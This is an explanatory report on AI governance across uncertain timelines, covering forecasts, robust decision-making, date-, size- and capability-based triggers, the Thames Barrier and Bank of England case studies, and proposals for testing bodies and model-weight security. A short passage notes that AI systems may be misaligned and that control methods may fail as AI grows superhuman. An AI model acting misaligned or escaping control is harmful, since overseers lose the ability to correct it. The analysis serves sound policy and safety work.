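# AI governance and safety measures that work across timeline scenarios

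## Timelines, deep uncertainty and three ways to time a rule

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and international agreements through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence (AI) is developed and used. Much of it depends on timing. If a safeguard arrives after the danger, it is too late to prevent the harm, but introducing it ten years early costs money, slows useful work and may mean designing it for the wrong technology. The right time is hard to choose because nobody knows when AI will become capable enough to need the safeguard.

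An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The most informative timelines are probability distributions, giving, for example, some chance by 2028 and a larger one by 2040. Timelines often concern transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Serious estimates range from a year or two to several decades, so some governments, companies and researchers have looked for policies that would work whichever estimate is right. Their proposals include actions that would supposedly help whenever advanced AI arrives, company promises that take effect once a model reaches a stated ability, and laws and treaties that depend on a model's size or capability rather than on the date.

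### How far apart the forecasts are

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

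The evidence that moved Lifland and colleagues most came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This was a real surprise, because less than three months earlier the most aggressive distribution from their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Several simple extrapolations they also ran point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Still, the main input is an estimate about a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

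Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for "full automation" (Patel, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the November update, disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed while AI systems learn to use it more efficiently for AI research. Each improvement helps them find more, and this continues long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

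Both men agreed that their probabilities are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. A person who gives a one-in-five chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 has plenty of reason to prepare for one. The two men's interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had moved towards Kokotajlo's view two weeks earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

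The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while superforecasters put the 50% date at 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures together gives about a 20% overall chance by 2039 and 40%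 by 2050, though this is a rough procedure because the figures are medians of separate answers.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before METR's estimate, and its short-range forecasts already looked too low. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel did. How much earlier is hard to say, because skill at forecasting next year's test scores may not carry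 over to an event that has never happened.

Part of the spread comes from people forecasting different things. An AI that replaces researchers inside one company is a much lower bar than one that beats strong professionals in every office occupation at a tolerable price. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite an extreme case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report that language models largely drafted under human direction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions do not explain all of the spread. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

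Individual forecasters also revise their estimates, in both directions. Kokotajlo's moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By November the group was back at 2027 for the harder task of replacing researchers. A legislature that had based its dates on this group's forecasts would have needed to amend the law about twice a year.

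### Planning without an agreed forecast

Planners call this predicament deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, widens the definition to include disagreement about how the system works and how to value the possible results. AI timelines meet all three conditions. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a mechanism, the forecasters disagree about probabilities, and people who accept the same forecast may still disagree about how to weigh a lost year of medical progress against a small chance of catastrophe.

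A planner with no better estimate can always give each scenario an equal probability, but that probability depends on how the planner divides up the future. If the scenarios are "before 2030" and "2030 or later", the early one gets a half. If the later period is split into decades, the early one's share falls to a fifth or a tenth, though nobody has learned anything. When the best policy depends on that probability, the planner's choice of periods determines the policy.

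The alternative grew partly out of an argument at RAND about war games. In 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a task force on a two-month voyage to retake them. Some RAND researchers championed computer simulations of combat, and while the ships were at sea, sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight rather than predictions. The sceptics reasonably asked what use insight was from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. The eventual answer was that a model too crude to predict a war might still help a commander choose which ships to bring, by showing which choices go badly wrong and under what conditions.

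RAND researchers built on that idea to develop a method called Robust Decision Making. It starts with the candidate policies, whereas the traditional "predict-then-act" approach starts with agreement on a forecast and then picks the policy that does best under it. Analysts list the policies and everything uncertain that could affect them, then build a computer model that connects the two to results people care about. They run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of circumstances, without declaring any of these the likely one, and search the results for the conditions that separate the policy's failures from its successes. They might find, for example, that a water plan fails whenever demand grows quickly and rainfall drops by a tenth. Planners can then revise the plan, or debate whether those conditions are worth worrying about, and run the analysis again. They are looking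 for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, though it may not be the best in any.

An early application compared four policies on greenhouse gases: taxing carbon, subsidising low-emission technology, doing both and doing neither. The analysts generated 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. The exercise was designed to find a robust choice without predicting which future would occur, and it favoured doing both.

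People working on AI policy have mostly adopted the attitude without the simulations. That is understandable, since no trusted model connects, say, a licensing law to the chance of a disaster. But the climate analysts could show the conditions under which each option did badly, while someone who calls an AI policy robust is usually relying on judgement about a handful of scenarios, which may not include the one in which the policy fails.

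Adaptive planning deals with the same uncertainty by spreading decisions over time. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues describe plans that contain a strategic vision, commit to some short-term actions and establish a framework to guide later ones. Planners decide in advance which triggers will prompt the later actions. A trigger is an observable condition that brings an obligation or response into force once it is met. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise any plan that assumes a long timeline if either of two triggers is met: AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

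Choosing a sign to watch for is easier than detecting it early enough to act. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, a study of adaptation to climate change, treats timely detection as an unsolved problem for planners. A trigger has to allow for the lead time, which runs from noticing that a response is needed to having it in place. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) draw an analogy with epidemics. Closing a border does most good early, when the evidence is thin, and by the time the evidence is solid the disease may be everywhere. They argue that the case for intervening in AI could weaken over time in the same way. They also found that the revision mechanisms in prominent AI governance frameworks do not specify what information would prompt a change. They do not consider this necessarily a defect, because rules that try to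 foresee every contingency also tend to fail. Without specified triggers, though, the frameworks can be revised but are not adaptive plans in the full sense.

### Regret, and actions without it

Planners who refuse to rank scenarios by likelihood still need some way to compare policies, and the usual yardstick is regret: the gap, in a given scenario, between what a policy achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved. Suppose a household has an old boiler and no idea whether the winter will be mild or harsh. Keeping the boiler means a total bill of £1,000 in a mild winter and £5,000 in a harsh one, when it breaks down. With a new boiler the bill is £2,500 either way. Keeping the old one therefore carries no regret if the winter is mild and £2,500 of regret if it is harsh. Buying the new one carries £1,500 of regret in a mild winter and none in a harsh one. (A rule called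 minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, here the new boiler.)

Suppose a £30 draught strip for the front door would save £60 of fuel in a mild winter and £150 in a harsh one. Fitting it is a no-regret action, which is one said to be worth its cost in every scenario considered. The household can fit the strip now, even if it still disagrees about the boiler.

The term "no-regret" is slightly misleading, because a no-regret action only has to beat doing nothing, whereas regret measures the distance from the best alternative. If spending the same £30 on insulating the hot-water tank would have saved £200, the household that bought the draught strip has some regret. The list of scenarios may also be too short. A tenant who fits the strip in November has wasted the money if they learn in December that the landlord is about to demolish the house, a possibility that neither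 the mild-winter nor the harsh-winter scenario included.

### One obligation in three forms

Most AI rules say what a developer must do. They also have to settle when the duty begins, and lawmakers have three basic ways to do that. Take an imaginary obligation to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run:

- From 1 January 2029, every developer of a general-purpose AI model must store its weights on systems that can withstand a foreign intelligence service.
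- Every developer that uses more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model must store its weights on such systems.
- Every developer whose model can break into a well-defended company network without human help must store its weights on such systems.

The version with the calendar date is a date-based rule. It scores best on legal certainty, the principle that people bound by a rule must be able to tell in advance whether it applies to them and what it requires, because anyone can check the date. But the drafter has to guess the year in which the rule will be needed. If models that a spy agency would try to steal appear in 2027, the duty comes two years late. If they appear in 2045, developers will have paid for sixteen years of vaults for models of little interest to spies.

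Counting operations makes the rule size-based, meaning it applies above a measured size. Here the size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model; other rules use a company's revenue. A developer can work out its training compute before it begins, so it still knows in advance whether the rule will apply. The weakness is that compute does not reliably indicate danger. Kolt and colleagues report that a model's average error in training falls quite predictably as compute grows, while particular abilities can appear suddenly and unpredictably. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops identifying the dangerous models.

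A size limit can also determine roughly when a rule first applies, perhaps without the drafter intending it. Kolt and colleagues estimate that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. If that pace holds, it will take about a year and a half for the first developer to reach a limit set at ten times the training compute of the largest existing model.

The version about breaking into networks is a capability-based rule, because it takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability. It comes closest to what people fear. It also needs a test that someone can run and others will believe, and the developer may not learn the result until the model exists and its weights are already stored on an ordinary server. Experts can't reliably predict what the next model will be able to do. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the problems in the FrontierMath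 benchmark to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%.

A policy that names no date can still depend on a forecast of how fast AI will progress, which abilities will appear first, or whether the policy itself will help or harm. The capability-based rule is meant to work whether the ability arrives in 2027 or 2045. But if a secure facility takes eighteen months to build and models go from clumsy intruders to expert ones in six, developers cannot comply in time, so the rule depends on slower progress. If models can help design a dangerous virus before they can break into a network, their weights will be worth stealing before the rule applies, because its drafter assumed the abilities would come in a different order. Locking up the weights might also do harm by shutting out independent researchers who would have found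 a model's faults, and whether that harm outweighs the protection from theft may depend on how much time remains to find them. To assess a policy that its supporters recommend on every timeline, we need to know which of these forecasts it depends on and what happens if they are wrong.

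## Two policies tied to conditions instead of dates

Officials tied policies to conditions long before anyone suggested doing so for AI, and a few of those policies are old enough to judge. Since 2012, London's flood planners have used a plan whose deadlines move with the sea level. In August 2013, the Bank of England promised to leave interest rates unchanged until unemployment had fallen far enough, but it replaced the promise six months later. Both policies were meant to avoid fixed dates, but officials still had to guess how fast conditions were changing.

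### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates across the river near Woolwich, in east London. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs it, closes the gates when forecasters expect a tide to spill over the walls and embankments upstream. The barrier keeps out storm tides, which occur when a surge from the North Sea arrives on top of a high tide, so the upstream walls only have to keep out ordinary high tides. The walls downstream are higher because they have to keep out storm tides too. Together these defences protect 1.42 million people.

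A rising sea undermines this arrangement in two ways. Storm tides eventually become too high for the barrier. Ordinary high tides also begin to threaten the upstream walls, so the agency has to close the gates more often. This leaves less time for maintenance and makes the barrier more likely to fail when London needs it. The agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average.

Nobody knows when the river will reach those limits. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 onwards. In the highest scenario of the official 2018 climate projections, it rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, an average of more than 10 mm a year.

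The Environment Agency's answer was the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first decade, lists the ten indicators its officials track. Several are physical: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, erosion, habitat, the condition of the walls and the operation of the barrier. The rest cover the people and property at risk, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flooding. Officials check the indicators every five years and revise the whole plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. After a review they can move a deadline, change the recommended works or switch to a different sequence of works, which they call a pathway.

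The planners keep the height of each stage of wall-building the same between reviews and change only the owners' deadline for reaching it, so the engineering doesn't have to start again whenever the climate projections change. For example, some upstream walls will need to be about 50 cm higher. The owners will have to raise them sooner if the sea rises faster than expected, but can wait if it rises more slowly.

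The pathways differ mainly in what happens to the barrier. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives seven options. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, or turn four areas of marsh into flood storage to lower the peak of storm tides and upgrade the barrier later. It could build a new barrier further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. It could also add a second set of gates, with locks for ships, at any of the three sites. The costs and benefits of the four options without a second set of gates are very close, so the agency has not chosen yet. The drawback of waiting is that the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it decides, and land along the estuary is in heavy demand.

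A 2023 revision moved several deadlines. The table combines the original dates with those in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and in the current schedule.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls, first stage | 2040 | 2040 | none |
| Raise upstream walls, first stage | 2065 | 2050 | 15 years earlier |
| Choose the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years earlier |
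| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 | none |
| Raise upstream walls, second stage | 2100 | 2090 | 10 years earlier |

The agency moved the decision about the barrier ten years earlier, even though it still expected to need the result in 2070. After a decade of working on the plan, officials had learned that the work took longer than they had expected. The original plan left 20 years between the choice and a working barrier, and the new one leaves 30, to allow for planning and approval before construction starts. The agency also raised its estimate of planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

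A simulation persuaded the planners to make the 15-year change to the upstream walls before the closure record showed a clear trend. In 2021 the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase in the number of closures a year. Most years had five or fewer, but the winter of 2013–14 had 50. Brand and Haigh describe the simulation in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. It generates many possible futures from different combinations of sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and forecasting error, and counts the closures in each. The averages pointed to trouble well before 2065.

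So the plan does depend on forecasts of the sea and other things. The closure projections, for instance, include an assumption that by 2040 forecasters will predict every high tide to within 20 cm. If they can't, the agency will close the gates as a precaution more often and need higher walls sooner.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that even the revised dates may be too late. Senior agency officials had told ministers that London may need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060 because the gates are closing more often than expected, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). Closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the higher upstream walls that are meant to keep them below 50. Building the replacement could take up to 30 years, so the latest safe start is between 2020 and 2030. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that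 may fail sooner* that ministers may have to decide almost immediately, and that some in the agency doubt the upstream works are feasible because so many landowners have to take part.

The agency's published schedule still gives 2070 as the date for the new barrier, and the agency has confirmed only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the existing one. The plan has lasted because officials can change its deadlines without abandoning it. This flexibility is an advantage, but it doesn't give builders more time when officials bring a deadline forward.

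### The Bank of England's promise

In the summer of 2013 the British economy was starting to recover from the financial crisis. Bank Rate, the interest rate that the Bank of England sets, was 0.5%, and the Bank worried that early good news would lead people to expect higher rates. Lenders would then charge more, households would spend less and the recovery might stall. On 7 August the Bank of England (2013) announced that it did not intend to raise Bank Rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Unemployment had been 7.8% in the three months to May, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*.

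The promise had three exceptions, which the Bank called "knockouts". It would lapse if the Bank's rate-setting committee judged that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%, half a point above target. It would also lapse if people stopped expecting inflation to stay near the target in the medium term, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates had become a serious threat that regulators could not contain by other means. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) record that eight of the rate-setting committee's nine members voted in favour. The ninth, Martin Weale, supported the idea but wanted the inflation test to use a shorter time horizon.

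The committee had considered naming a period of time instead. It decided against this because it wanted people to understand what it was waiting for, and linking rates to the state of the economy seemed the clearest way to show them. The reasons for choosing unemployment appear in the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013): it is widely understood, statisticians seldom revise it much, and it relates directly to how much spare capacity the economy has. The committee also insisted that 7% was a "threshold" and not a "trigger", by which it meant that reaching 7% would prompt a fresh look at the economy and wouldn't automatically raise the rate. (In the vocabulary used here 7% was a trigger all the same, but the response it brought into force was a reassessment.)

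All of this was sensible, and arguably better designed than most proposals for AI, but the forecast behind it was a problem. The committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the end of its forecast period as after it, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), whose probability chart runs to the third quarter of 2016. City A.M. turned the condition back into a date, with a headline that ruled out an early rate rise and pointed to the second half of 2016.

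Unemployment fell much faster than that. By November, almost all the economists in a Reuters survey expected the committee to lower its unemployment forecast, according to the minutes of that month's meeting (Bank of England, 2013). In December the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, expected unemployment to reach 7% in the second quarter of 2015 (OBR, 2013), which was also much too late. In April 2014 the Office for National Statistics reported a rate of 6.9% for the three months to February.

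The Bank's middle estimate was therefore out by about two and a half years. It had in effect expected unemployment to fall by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, but the actual pace was about 1.2 points a year, nearly five times as fast. The committee had warned that the pace depended on productivity. If each worker produced more as demand recovered, employers would need fewer new staff and unemployment would fall slowly. Productivity instead stayed weak, and employers hired more staff as demand recovered.

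The Bank changed the guidance before unemployment reached the threshold. The new version, which Economics Online's *Forward guidance* dates to February 2014, had no unemployment threshold. The committee said it wanted to use up the economy's remaining spare capacity, which it put at 1–1.5% of GDP, before raising rates, and that any rises would be gradual. Spare capacity is closer to what the committee cared about, but people can't look it up in a monthly release, so they lost the simple test that had made the original promise attractive.

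Bank Rate did not rise above 0.5% until August 2018, more than four years after unemployment fell below 7%. The 7% threshold was thus a poor guide to when the committee would want to act, and the Bank had also misjudged when unemployment would reach it. The Bank still kept its promise, which was only to wait until then and reconsider. Its mistake about timing did little harm beyond some lost credibility, because a central bank can change its interest rate at its next meeting. A proportionally similar error in the Thames plan could leave London with a barrier that no longer works and a replacement only half built.

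### How early a trigger has to be

The difference between a response that takes an afternoon and one that takes 30 years can be put into a formula. Let X be the level of some indicator at which harm begins. Suppose the indicator rises by g a year, and the response takes T years from the moment someone notices the need for it. While people are preparing the response, the indicator goes on rising, by g × T in total. If they start when it stands at L, it will have reached L + gT by the time they finish. For the response to be ready before the harm begins, L + gT must be no greater than X, so:

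L ≤ X − gT

A replacement for the Thames Barrier has a lead time of 30 years. If the sea rises by 1.4 mm a year, the long-run average at Southend, it will rise 4.2 cm in that time, so the agency can start when the water is about 4 cm below the level at which the current barrier becomes inadequate. At the more recent 3.6 mm a year, it has to start at 11 cm below, and at the average pace of the highest official scenario, at 31 cm below. The dangerous level and the lead time are the same in all three cases, so the trigger moves by 27 cm purely because of the assumed speed. Because the rise is accelerating, g has to be the average speed over the next 30 years, which is a forecast, and the speed in the tide-gauge records will be too low.

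For the Bank, T was close to zero. That makes gT negligible, so a trigger can be set at X however fast the indicator moves.

Measures of AI ability tend to grow by multiplication, so the rule needs another form. If an indicator doubles every d months and the response takes T months, the indicator will double T/d times during the response, which multiplies it by 2 to the power T/d. Starting from L, it ends at L × 2^(T/d), and this must not exceed X:

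L ≤ X ÷ 2^(T/d)

Suppose T, the time it takes to put a safeguard in place, is 24 months. If the dangerous ability doubles every 7 months, it will double about 3.4 times over that period and grow nearly 11-fold, so the trigger has to be set at about one eleventh of X. If the ability doubles every 4 months, it will double six times, and the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth of X. For safeguards that nobody has built yet, such as some of those Anthropic has planned for more capable models, any figure for T is partly guesswork.

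Both doubling times are realistic. METR measures the length of a software task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. It originally found that the length of task AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months. At that pace, a response that takes 24 months to put in place needs a trigger at about one forty-eighth of X.

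A government might decide that the danger begins when a model can complete, four times out of five, software projects that take an expert a working month, or 160 hours. It should then start work on its safeguard when models manage tasks of about 15 hours if the doubling time is seven months, or 3.3 hours if it is 4.3 months. By this four-in-five measure, the Mythos preview stood at just over three hours in May 2026, so the government would still have had time to spare with the seven-month doubling time, but should have been about to start with the 4.3-month one. METR's doubling times are for tasks that models complete half the time, so the comparison assumes that the four-in-five measure grows at the same pace.

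Real triggers have to be set even lower, because nobody watches an indicator continuously. London's planners check theirs every five years. If a regulator tests models every six months, the indicator can cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the regulator has to add six months to the lead time. With a four-month doubling time, allowing for 30 months instead of 24 lowers the trigger from 1/64 of X to about 1/180. A test for such a low level may measure something quite unlike the ability people fear, and legislators may find it hard to believe that such a weak model calls for an expensive response.

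Each of these triggers relies on a forecast of how fast abilities will grow instead of a date, and a wrong forecast has much the same effect as a wrong date. A regulator who expects abilities to double every seven months sets the trigger at one eleventh of X. If they actually double every four months, the harm begins about 14 months after the trigger is met, and the safeguard arrives ten months late. If the regulator instead expects four months and sets the trigger at one sixty-fourth of X, but the true figure is seven, the safeguard is ready 18 months before anyone needs it. Expecting seven months when the true figure is four is a good deal smaller error than the Bank's nearly fivefold error about unemployment.

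Shortening the response makes the forecast matter less. With a lead time of 6 months instead of 24, the trigger should be set at a little over half of X if abilities double every seven months, and at a little over a third if they double every four. A regulator who can't tell which rate is right could choose the lower figure without acting far too early. The Environment Agency does something similar when it secures land for barriers it may never build. Securing the land costs money now but removes one slow step from the response.

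## Actions said to be worth taking whenever advanced AI arrives

Many of the no-regret actions proposed for AI are meant to save time later by starting early. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an early list of four no-regret actions in *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), published in his newsletter, *Import AI*: building up independent organisations that test AI models, having governments monitor AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity generation, and improving security at the leading AI companies. Clark thought all four would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

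He wrote that the four actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems came as early as late 2026 or 2027. He then described stronger measures that people might regret if AI came late. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made their employees miserable, but this would slow their work, and they might abandon it after a few years. Governments could require outside testing before release, but this might provoke a backlash like the one over California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Campaigners could publicise specific ways AI could be misused, but officials might stop listening if the misuses never happened, and some people might copy them if they did.

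Both of Clark's lists include security and testing, and they differ mainly in how much of each they include. Some extra security is a no-regret action, but enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service may not be. Judging whether "better security" is worthwhile on every timeline therefore requires knowing how much is proposed.

Later lists resemble Clark's. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. They prefer these measures because each would stay useful even if transformative AI came from a technique that nobody uses today. But they warn that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not mature in time, so they advise starting immediately and prioritising whatever can be done quickly. That advice leans towards short timelines, since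 a planner who was sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2050 would have little reason to prefer quick actions.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they hire experts, collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and test models. It concedes that this approach would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, and might not be enough if transformative AI were imminent.

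Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, use the more modest label "low-regret". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they require each action to have low costs or clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. Their list includes tighter controls on chip exports to China, though the value of these controls may depend on the timeline. It also includes expanding the electricity supply, but they cite a government review that found new American transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so a line proposed today will not help by 2027.

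### What two opposed camps agree on

In July 2025, some researchers with very different expectations of AI spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Several of them then worked with colleagues on a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027* and expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, wrote it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually.

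All five agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build their own expertise. They also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI rapidly.

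Regular outside audits during training go further than Clark's no-regret list. They are close to the compulsory testing that Clark feared people might regret, but Narayanan and Kapoor supported the audits even though they did not expect powerful AI soon.

The two camps still disagreed about how much the measures could achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that control methods other than alignment would help manage the risks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected those methods to fail as AI became more superhuman, so they put far more weight on solving alignment.

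They had also agreed on a forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that AI matching top humans at virtually everything would probably not have arrived. That forecast now looks too conservative. Fist and colleagues note that by 2026 AI was regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics, and by November Kokotajlo and Lifland saw a substantial chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. Auditing models is no less worthwhile if they improve sooner, but there is less time to train the auditors.

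### A public testing body

One way to test the label "no-regret" is to ask whether three actions from these lists would be worth taking if transformative AI arrived in 2027, 2035 or 2050.

The US government already has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for which Congress set aside $10 million in fiscal year 2026. Fist and colleagues want it to have at least $84 million a year, and IFP has recommended a staff of 184. A congressman sponsoring legislation to establish CAISI in law thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

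If transformative AI arrives in 2027, most of the new money will come too late. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years, so the government would have to rely mainly on the people it already has. The money does the most good if transformative AI arrives in 2035, because experienced staff would be in place before the most dangerous models appeared. If it arrives in 2050, the government will have spent about $2 billion by then, at $84 million a year. The spending would have brought some benefit before then, since existing models can already help hackers, but many of the early tests would be obsolete.

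Fist and colleagues also recommend that the government spend $80 million a year on a system to look for new pathogens in wastewater and among travellers. The system would be useful against natural epidemics as well as those someone created with AI's help.

There is reasonable evidence that a public body can get access to advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests them before release and shares results with its US counterpart, CAISI, and the two have run joint tests. It is much harder to show how many accidents or attacks this has prevented. CAISI's recent history also shows how easily a government can waste such a body, in ways that more money would not have fixed. The White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in April 2026, partly, by some accounts, because he had worked at Anthropic (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). In June the administration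 stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

### Security for model weights

Security specialists grade the protection of model weights on a five-level scale that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND notes in a later study that the measures at the lower levels largely match good industry practice. These measures are cheap enough to make sense on almost any timeline. The highest level, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

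Stopping such an attacker requires changing how a company works. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's researchers use a network with no outside connection. The model weights sit in still more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Staff who need to move more than that have to carry it out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these measures require secure buildings and chips with features that take years to develop, and may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

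They want AI companies to have the option of this protection by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A company that prepares the buildings and chips but leaves the strictest rules switched off has spent money but hasn't yet slowed its researchers, so it loses less if it turns out to be wrong about the danger. It has also cut its lead time to six months, so it can wait for much stronger evidence of danger before switching those rules on.

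None of that will be ready if transformative AI arrives in 2027. A data centre that only runs finished models might be, because it can use fixed software and very limited connections, which people developing a new model would find very hard to work under. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that one can be built now with proven technology. Fist and colleagues cite RAND cost estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full-scale version.

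On the 2035 timeline the preparation could be finished years ahead, and builders would save money by including security from the start instead of adding it later. By 2050 the benefit is less clear. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, so barriers to acquiring it work only for a limited time. Preventing the theft of a model, for example, doesn't stop a rival from training its own a few years later. Sytsma would use the time to guard the other things an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm. For a biological weapon that might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would compete with model security for the same money.

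There is no known case yet of an AI company using Security Level 5 protections to resist a determined state. The evidence for these protections comes from older practice, since the draft standard borrows from the rules for government intelligence facilities and from an established American catalogue of security controls. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. Warnings have had limited effect. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND called for investment "starting today", and two years later Fist and colleagues wrote that AI companies still could not stop well-resourced states from stealing weights.

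### Monitoring the economy

Clark has long wanted governments to track AI's effects. According to *GPT2 five years on*, he and his colleagues asked for this in 2019 when they announced GPT-2, an early language model. He didn't estimate the cost in his 2025 list, but tracking mainly requires surveys, access to company data and analysts, which should cost far less than a secure data centre.

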